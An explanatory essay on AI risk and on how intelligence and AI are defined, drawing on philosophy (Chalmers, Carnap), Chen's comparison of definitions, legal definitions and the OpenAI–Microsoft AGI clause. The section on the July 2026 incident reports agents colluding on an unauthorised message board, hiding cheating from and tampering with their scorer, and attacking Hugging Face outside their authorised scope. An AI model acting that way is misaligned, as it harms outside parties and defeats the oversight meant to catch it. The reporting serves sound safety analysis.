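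Byrnes lists training, external competition and internal competition as reasons to expect the kind of ruthless AI to which instrumental convergence fully applies. He calls all three "directionally valid". According to an automatic summary of *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he holds that convergence is not inevitable but becomes likely in very capable agents that learn by trial and error and have preferences about outcomes.

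*Where I'm at with AI risk* asks why training wouldn't produce constrained goals like those of people, who want coffee but would not murder anyone to get it. Killing everyone would presumably earn a massive penalty in training. The answer depends on whether a system learns from the penalty to avoid the harmful act or only to avoid being caught. Testers who see only the results may be unable to tell which it has learned.

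### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence. AI agents working on a cybersecurity test at OpenAI went far outside their authorised scope and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI. They published their findings that August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

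According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents had already found a general way to cheat on the test, but they mistakenly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them if their cheating was obvious. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Some were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for shared computing resources and credentials.

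| Finding | Account it supports |
|---|---|
| Agents worked for days on ways around an obstacle | Yudkowsky and Soares's, since this is the persistence they expect from training on hard tasks |
| The most common motive was to fool the scorer | Drexler's, since the aim came from the task and not from a general wish for power |
| Some agents deliberately ended their own runs so that others could learn about the scorer | Drexler's, since animals with a basic drive to survive rarely do this, but also Bostrom's view that a shared goal can matter more than one copy |
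| Hundreds of separate agents cooperated without permission | The pessimists', since separating systems did not keep them apart |
| Agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people | Drexler's, since they were not generally plotting against humans |

Drexler objects to stories in which all highly intelligent systems inevitably coordinate and rebel. The July agents did coordinate, but about 500 of those on the message board did not join the attack. One agent, quoted in a discussion of the *Brief independent investigation*, declined because it judged the activity malicious. These agents are counterexamples to the claim that all capable systems rebel, but their refusal did not protect Hugging Face because the 700 others were enough to carry out the attack.

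Many agents expected to fail if the scorer noticed their cheating, but the prospect of this penalty led them to try to hide the cheating rather than stop. Their motive seemed harmless, but that is not very reassuring, because they did not need any hostility towards Hugging Face to attack it, just as Bostrom's calculator of pi would not need to hate the people who might switch it off.

These findings are limited, partly because an agent's written reasoning may leave out some of what determines its behaviour. Most of the activity also came from one unreleased model, which the investigators call "highly persistent", while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%, so the incident is weak evidence about how a typical model behaves. It also doesn't show that training caused the behaviour. OpenAI has reported that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May onwards, which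 makes a connection plausible, but the investigators were not asked to confirm this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, one of METR's open questions is whether particular training runs reinforced such misbehaviour.

### Would a human-like system be safer?

A machine's motives would be easier to guess if they were human. Bostrom lists inheritance as one way to predict what a superintelligence would do. If engineers made a digital copy of a person's brain, the copy might keep that person's motives, although copying errors could corrupt them. He argues that an artificial mind not modeled on a human could be stranger than an extraterrestrial, because an extraterrestrial would have evolved and so would probably care about food, injury and offspring.

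Bostrom also thought in 2012 that simple goals such as counting sand would be easier to build into an AI than human-like values. That is less obvious for language models, which learn from human writing.

Byrnes studies hypothetical AI that would learn and form motives as the brain does. He says developers could try to make such a system safe either by deciding what it should try to do and building it to do that, or by giving it versions of the innate drives behind human compassion and moral feeling. An advantage of using human drives is that people sometimes behave altruistically, so a mind with such motives is clearly possible, but nature offers no example of a powerful mind under reliable control. Byrnes recommends studying both approaches because nobody knows whether either will work.

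Human drives also include some that nobody would want in a powerful machine. Byrnes would leave out lust for power, teenage rebellion and pleasure in other people's misfortune. He thinks compassion for friends and pleasure in others' misfortune depend on separate brain circuits, so engineers might strengthen the first and remove the second. But he warns that some good and bad drives may be impossible to separate.

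Language models can pick up ambition and deceit from human writing, without having any innate drives. In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler considers such learned patterns easier to change than basic drives because they depend on context. He may be right, but testers can also more easily miss behaviour that appears only in certain contexts.

Even a system with well-chosen human drives would resemble people only in part. According to Byrnes, it would probably grow up without a human body or community, its makers would have copied the relevant circuits imperfectly, and it might have ten times as many simulated neurons as a brain could hold. If it were within the human range in every respect, the case for its safety would be simple, because whatever is true of people would be true of it. Without that argument, its makers would need a detailed theory of how drives and experience combine to produce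 morality, which Byrnes says would fill a textbook that nobody has written. Greater intelligence might also change the system's motives. Byrnes sees no clear link between intelligence and motives in people, and contrasts the mathematician Emmy Noether, whom he considers both brilliant and good, with the physicist William Shockley, whom he considers brilliant but not good.

Byrnes argues that a good upbringing can't replace innate drives, because affection produces a kind adult only in a creature whose drives respond to it in the right way. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving homes from birth, and some of these stories end in terrible injuries. *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* applies the same reasoning to AI in general. It supports comparing AI with people, but argues that training a system to act well or to understand ethics probably won't be enough, because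 humans have innate mechanisms that create and preserve concern for others, and these are weaker or absent in psychopaths and in every AI system so far.

If this is right, the similarities researchers have found between language models and people do not support an argument that the models are safe. A model may form plurals as people do and make some of the same mistakes on puzzles, but neither is evidence that it cares what happens to anyone. Its fluent human speech could even add to the risk by encouraging users to trust it as they would a person who talked that way.

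### Does danger require a human-like mind?

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, Venkatesh Rao argues that the fear of superintelligent AI is a form of anthropomorphism. In his view, people take vague words for their own traits, such as "intelligence" and "intention", add "super" to them, and imagine a machine that fits the description. They support this with measurable trends, such as the growing number of moves a program can look ahead. Rao replies that by this standard a printed bus timetable "thinks" a thousand moves ahead and is smarter than anyone who can't memorise it.

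Rao thinks words like "intention" make sense only for something that has experiences, in the sense that there is something it is like to be a bat. He argues that experience requires a coherent world, which a child gets from having a body in a particular place. He considers text from the internet a junk heap of records rather than a world, so he sees no sense in talking about a superintelligent GPT-3. He thinks a robot that learned through its body might be different, but that it is about as likely to lead to a special alignment problem as we are to discover that ghosts are real. He expects ordinary engineering to deal with the risks of AI.

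Byrnes answered Rao in a forum discussion of *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*. If a powerful agent can learn only through a robot body, he wrote, then sooner or later people will train one that way. It could then presumably move to a virtual body and copy itself, so the need for a body would not limit it for long. He asked Rao which step he doubted: that anyone would build such an AI, that it could crush humanity, or that it would want to. Byrnes thinks all three are possible.

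Byrnes's reply shows that Rao's conclusion doesn't follow even if Rao's theory of experience is correct. The July incident is a more direct objection, because the agents attacked Hugging Face through software, without robot bodies. Whether they had experiences made no difference to the company. Rao is right that people project human traits onto machines, but he makes an anthropocentric mistake of his own by treating human-like experience as a condition for a special kind of danger.

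His comparison with ordinary engineering is more useful. Better isolation and monitoring, both familiar remedies, might have prevented the July attack or stopped it sooner. But unlike a bridge with a hidden crack, a persistent agent may try to influence its own inspection, and engineers have to allow for that.

### The same agents under different definitions

A definition can make the inference from intelligence to danger valid without making it easier to tell whether a particular machine is dangerous. If "intelligent" means "pursues goals of its own", an evaluator has to find out whether a machine has such goals before calling it intelligent, which is as hard as the original question. Similarly, if "human-like" is defined to include kindness, an evaluator has to find out whether a machine is kind before calling it human-like.

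The definitions of intelligence in this debate would classify the July agents differently, but choosing one over another would not have changed what happened to Hugging Face. Wang's definition would probably count the agents as partly intelligent, while Farrell and colleagues would probably deny that the underlying models were intelligent agents at all.

A definition can still affect safety by directing people's attention. If a company regards its AI as a set of services, it may check what each service is allowed to do and overlook the messages between them. One that regards each copy as a separate agent may examine its reasoning but miss what hundreds of copies can do together. Waiting for "human-level" AI before taking precautions may mean waiting too long, since a system can be worse than people at many things and still be good enough at breaking into computers to be dangerous. The July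 investigators learned most by combining approaches: they read individual agents' reasoning to find the apparent motive, and had to study the whole group to understand how the agents had acted on it.

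## Is this more than a dispute about words?

Two people could agree on everything the investigators found about the July agents and still argue over whether those agents were intelligent. A sceptic would say they disagree only about what the word "intelligent" means.

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it, because the same side of the squirrel always faces him. Once the parties separate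 these two meanings, they have nothing more to find out about the man or the squirrel.

Arguments about whether a frozen language model is intelligent are often merely verbal. Two people may agree that a model can draft a good contract and that nothing it reads today will change its parameters. One calls it intelligent because it drafts well, and the other refuses to because it learns nothing lasting. Chalmers's remedy, as *Chalmers's Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control* summarises it, is to ban the disputed word, give each meaning its own new word, and see whether any real disagreement remains. Here the new words might be "performer" and "learner". Both people agree that the model is a performer and not a learner, so no real disagreement remains. Cohnitz (2020) writes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that we should declare a merely verbal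 dispute finished.

The sceptic is therefore right about some arguments over intelligence. Hassabis's quarrel with LeCun over whether humans are "general" is much smaller once each side says which tasks it means. But even if nobody used the word "intelligence", Drexler and the pessimists would still disagree about whether training on hard tasks gives a system lasting goals, and critics of Lewis and Mitchell would still say the models in the letter-puzzle study failed at counting, not analogy. Experiments can help settle both questions.

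### Carnap's method

A verbal dispute can still have a better and a worse answer. Chalmers quotes Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, who insists that the whale is a fish although he knows that it has lungs and warm blood. Ishmael and the naturalist Linnaeus could agree on every fact about whales, but biologists had good reason to follow Linnaeus in calling them mammals. If we know that an animal is a mammal, we can infer that it breathes air and feeds its young on milk, which is much more than we can infer from knowing only that it swims in the sea.

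The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of improvement explication, which means replacing a vague concept with a clearer and more exact one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, no replacement is "correct", only more or less suitable for some purpose. Carnap gave four criteria for a good replacement, which Wang later adapted for definitions of intelligence.

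| Criterion | What it asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to ordinary use | The new concept works in most cases where people used the old one | "Fish" still includes trout, though no longer whales |
| Exactness | Clear rules for using it, with links to other exact concepts | A temperature in degrees instead of "warm" |
| Fruitfulness | It helps scientists to state general laws | Temperature appears in many laws of physics |
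| Simplicity | It is as simple as the other criteria allow | Of two equally fruitful concepts, scientists prefer the simpler |

The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems exist only because ordinary language is imprecise. How much Strawson's objection matters for intelligence depends on why someone asks. An engineer who wants to know which of two programs is more intelligent may be satisfied with a figure for how fast each one learns. But a user who asks because she wonders whether a program understands her would get an answer to a different question.

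### Chen's comparison

In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen (2026) applies Carnap's criteria to six definitions, looking for one that allows a fair comparison between people and AI systems. The table condenses his verdicts, which he gives in words. The last row is his own proposal.

| Intelligence as | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
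| What IQ tests measure | Poor: leaves out infants and animals | Good, unless AI gets separate tests | High for people, doubtful for AI | Poor |
| Solving complex problems | Mixed | Poor: "complex" is vague | Weak for very capable systems | Very good |
| Maximising reward | Poor | Weak: "reward" differs between people and AI | Weak for comparing people with AI | Very good |
| Adapting to an environment | Poor: includes bacteria | Can be high | Limited, since nobody can test every environment | Very good |
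| Learning efficiently | Poor | Weak: "learning" differs between people and AI | Satisfactory | Weaker |
| Predicting | Incomplete | Some weaknesses | High | Very good |
| Predicting and benefiting | High | High | High | Slightly weaker |

Some of his objections are that definitions of intelligence lead to strange results. If intelligence is solving problems, a man inside a very strong and fast robot is more intelligent than the same man without it. If it is maximising reward, a laundry robot that earns reward by washing dirty clothes might dirty clean ones to earn more. If it is prediction alone, a weather forecasting system is intelligent.

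Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability "to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". Suppose two people both foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil now because it will soon be cheaper, while the other reserves all the olive presses and rents them out at a profit. Their predictions are equally good, but Chen thinks the second person is more intelligent because she gains more from hers. He would test a laundry robot in a simulated world by asking it when to hang the clothes out and when to bring them in, then measuring how wet they are at the end.

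In the laundry test, dry clothes benefit the robot's owner, so the definition needs to specify whose benefit counts. If the owner's does, a weather service also qualifies as intelligent when its forecasts help the farmers who run it. If only the system's own benefit counts, the system must have interests, and Drexler's services don't qualify, however useful they are. Chen leans towards requiring interests. He says that today's commercial AI systems are not intelligent, partly because they lack a sense of their own benefit and partly because they predict only in response to a stimulus, without exploring possibilities for themselves. The claim about exploring now looks outdated, since GPT-6 Astra could hardly have done so well on ARC-AGI-3, whose games come with no explanation, unless it formed guesses and tried them.

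### Does ordinary use bring the human back?

Chen criticises existing definitions as anthropocentric, but his own judgments depend on where each definition ranks humans. His main complaint against learning efficiency is that it conflicts with common beliefs, because it would make children more intelligent than adults and AI far more intelligent than people. The result about AI is a poor reason to reject a definition. Chen wants a definition to find out how people and machines compare, so he cannot also require the comparison to come out as most people expect.

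Chen's premise is doubtful too. He points out that AI systems can memorise hundreds of thousands of data points in a short time. But Chollet measures how much experience a system needs, not how long it takes, and a language model trains on far more text than any child hears. Chen also calls his own definition exact because it fits human prediction more closely, but a definition can resemble human thinking and still be vague.

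Carnap's criterion requires much less than this. A biologist's definition of "fish" has to include trout, but it doesn't have to measure other fish by how much they resemble trout. Likewise, a definition of intelligence has to apply to ordinary people, but it doesn't have to place them at the top or use them as the unit of measurement. "Warm" began as a word for something people feel, and thermometer readings match what people feel in most cases. When the two differ, as when a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one from the same drawer, we trust the thermometer.

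Physicists could set aside how warm something feels to the hand because temperature appeared in laws that worked. No definition of intelligence yet appears in comparable laws, and Chen accepts that only later science can show whether a definition is fruitful. Until then, similarity to ordinary use matters more than it would in physics. Because people mostly use the word "intelligent" about one another, Carnap's criterion tends at present to favour a human measure, though it doesn't require one.

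### Definitions in law

Whether an act counts as murder may be partly a question about a word, but as Chalmers notes, the answer can seriously affect people's lives. Legislators also want something different from a definition than scientists do. Brun (2016) distinguishes explication, which redesigns concepts to advance a theory, from making concepts more exact for purely practical reasons. A law on AI has to let companies and courts tell which systems it covers, but it doesn't have to capture the nature of intelligence.

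Section 238 of the US defence authorisation act for 2019 lists five kinds of thing that count as AI. Two entries refer to humans: systems that solve tasks requiring "human-like perception, cognition, planning" and similar abilities, and systems "designed to think or act like a human", with neural networks as an example. The other three cover systems that learn from data or work unsupervised "under varying and unpredictable circumstances", techniques for approximating a cognitive task, and systems designed to act rationally. A system has to fit only one entry, so one that fits any of these three counts as AI whether or not it resembles a human. The references to humans can still mislead, since a neural network that forecasts electricity demand does not think or act like a human. A presidential order of December 2020 used the same definition when it required civilian agencies to list their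 AI systems.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content and decisions. Its 2019 definition included the phrase "human-defined objectives". In 2023 the OECD changed this to "explicit or implicit objectives", which also covers a system that picks up its aims during training.

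Article 3 of the EU's AI Act (2024) uses almost the same words about inputs, inference and outputs, but adds that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Because the Act says "may", a frozen model can still qualify as AI, whereas a definition requiring lasting learning would exclude it. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out "rules defined solely by natural persons".

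| System | US section 238 | OECD | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple thermostat | Yes, if read literally, because it works unsupervised in unpredictable weather | Probably not, unless following a fixed rule counts as inferring | No |
| Chess program with hand-written rules | Probably, because it plans towards a goal | Probably | Probably not |
| Frozen language model | Yes, as a neural network | Yes | Yes |
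| Hospital supply network of people and programs | Only the programs | Only the programs | Only the programs |
| Ant colony | No, because it isn't artificial | No | No |

Guidelines that the European Commission published in February 2025 give a traditional chess program as an example of a system outside the EU's definition of AI, because it can assess positions without having learned from data. Current versions of Stockfish assess positions with a trained neural network, so they would probably fall inside the definition. Two programs could choose the same moves and still have a different legal status, because the definition depends on how a system turns inputs into outputs as well as on the inputs and outputs themselves.

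The Act defines generality without a human standard. A general-purpose model has to show "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. This definition avoids the question of whether humans are general, on which Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with Goldfeder and colleagues, but someone still has to decide what counts as competent. Many of the Act's duties depend on how people use a system. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk because of its purpose, regardless of how intelligent it is.

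Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that the language of AI misdirects public concern and derails law. He regards AI as what the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called a "family resemblance" concept, which covers things that have overlapping similarities but no single essential feature. Section 238 fits this description well, since its five entries overlap but have no feature common to all of them. The EU's definition is some evidence against his claim about law, because "infers" is almost the only word in it for mental activity.

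Political speech supports Sinha better. In September 2026 President Trump proposed to the United Nations that people call frontier AI "super intelligence". If today's systems take that name, officials will need another term for what Bostrom meant by superintelligence, a system that far outperforms people in practically everything. The new name wouldn't change what a system can do or, by itself, what a statute covers.

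### AGI as a contract term

For several years, a large amount of money depended on the definition of AGI. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end if OpenAI achieved AGI, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's charter defined AGI by comparison with humans at economically valuable work, but it provided no test. The news site The Information reported in December 2024 that, under a 2023 agreement between the companies, OpenAI would have AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

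By Carnap's criteria, the profit test is simple and much more exact than the charter. But it has almost no similarity to ordinary use, because a narrow but very popular product could pass it. The test also makes no comparison with human abilities, which shows that removing the human from a definition is not enough to make it a good one.

The companies also changed who would decide whether AGI had been reached. At first, OpenAI's board alone could declare it, as TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* explains. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. The table compares those terms with the ones that replaced them in April 2026.

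| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, up to a fixed total |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Until 2032, including models made after AGI | Until 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to secret research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or 2030, whichever comes first | No published change |
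| Who verifies AGI | The expert panel | No mention |

OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) both described the new payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and neither announcement mentions AGI. Willison infers from this phrase that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder reports the same. That seems right for the payments and the main licence, but the announcements don't mention research methods, which leaves a little doubt. When Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that he thought AGI had arrived, his opinion apparently had no effect on what OpenAI owed Microsoft. By then the companies had replaced AGI, a concept that was hard to test, with dates and a cap.

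### One definition or several?

Carnap's work on probability is a good precedent for using more than one definition. He found that people used the word both for how strongly evidence supports a claim and for how often something happens in the long run. Chen reports that Carnap thought no broader concept could cover both. "Intelligence" may be similar, since Drexler distinguishes learning from performing, two properties that a system can have separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Carnap's method allows several replacements for one concept, for different contexts or purposes.

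Octopuses are another reason to doubt that one ranking is enough. Hoffmann (2023), in *Fighting human hubris*, describes them as rather slow learners in laboratory mazes, yet some captive octopuses seem to discover within minutes that they can squirt water at bright lights to put them out. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms. Hoffmann concludes that intelligence takes several forms, although he accepts that they all involve adaptation to the environment. His evidence therefore supports using several measures of intelligence more strongly than it supports having several definitions.

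Experts do not agree on one definition. In a survey that Chen cites, Wang's definition was the most popular of nine, and 56% of respondents agreed with it. With several definitions, people can use the one that suits their purpose without waiting for others to agree. An employer can compare a system with the staff who do the work now, a researcher can measure how efficiently a system learns, and a hospital can record how much blood its supply network wastes.

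Having several definitions causes confusion when a result stated under one is read under another. Chen wants "more intelligent" to mean the same thing whether we compare two AI systems or two people, and he warns that using one word for separate concepts causes many unnecessary misunderstandings. For example, a company could truthfully call its new model more intelligent because it learns games in fewer moves, and a hospital might buy it expecting better diagnoses. Sellers can also pick the definition that makes their product look best.

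Specialists can reduce the confusion by naming the property they measured, as Chalmers's method recommends, but they have less influence over how everyone else uses the word "intelligence". *Chalmers's Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control* objects that the method assumes we control what our words mean. A laboratory can report learning and performance separately, but a newspaper may still print that one model is more intelligent than another.
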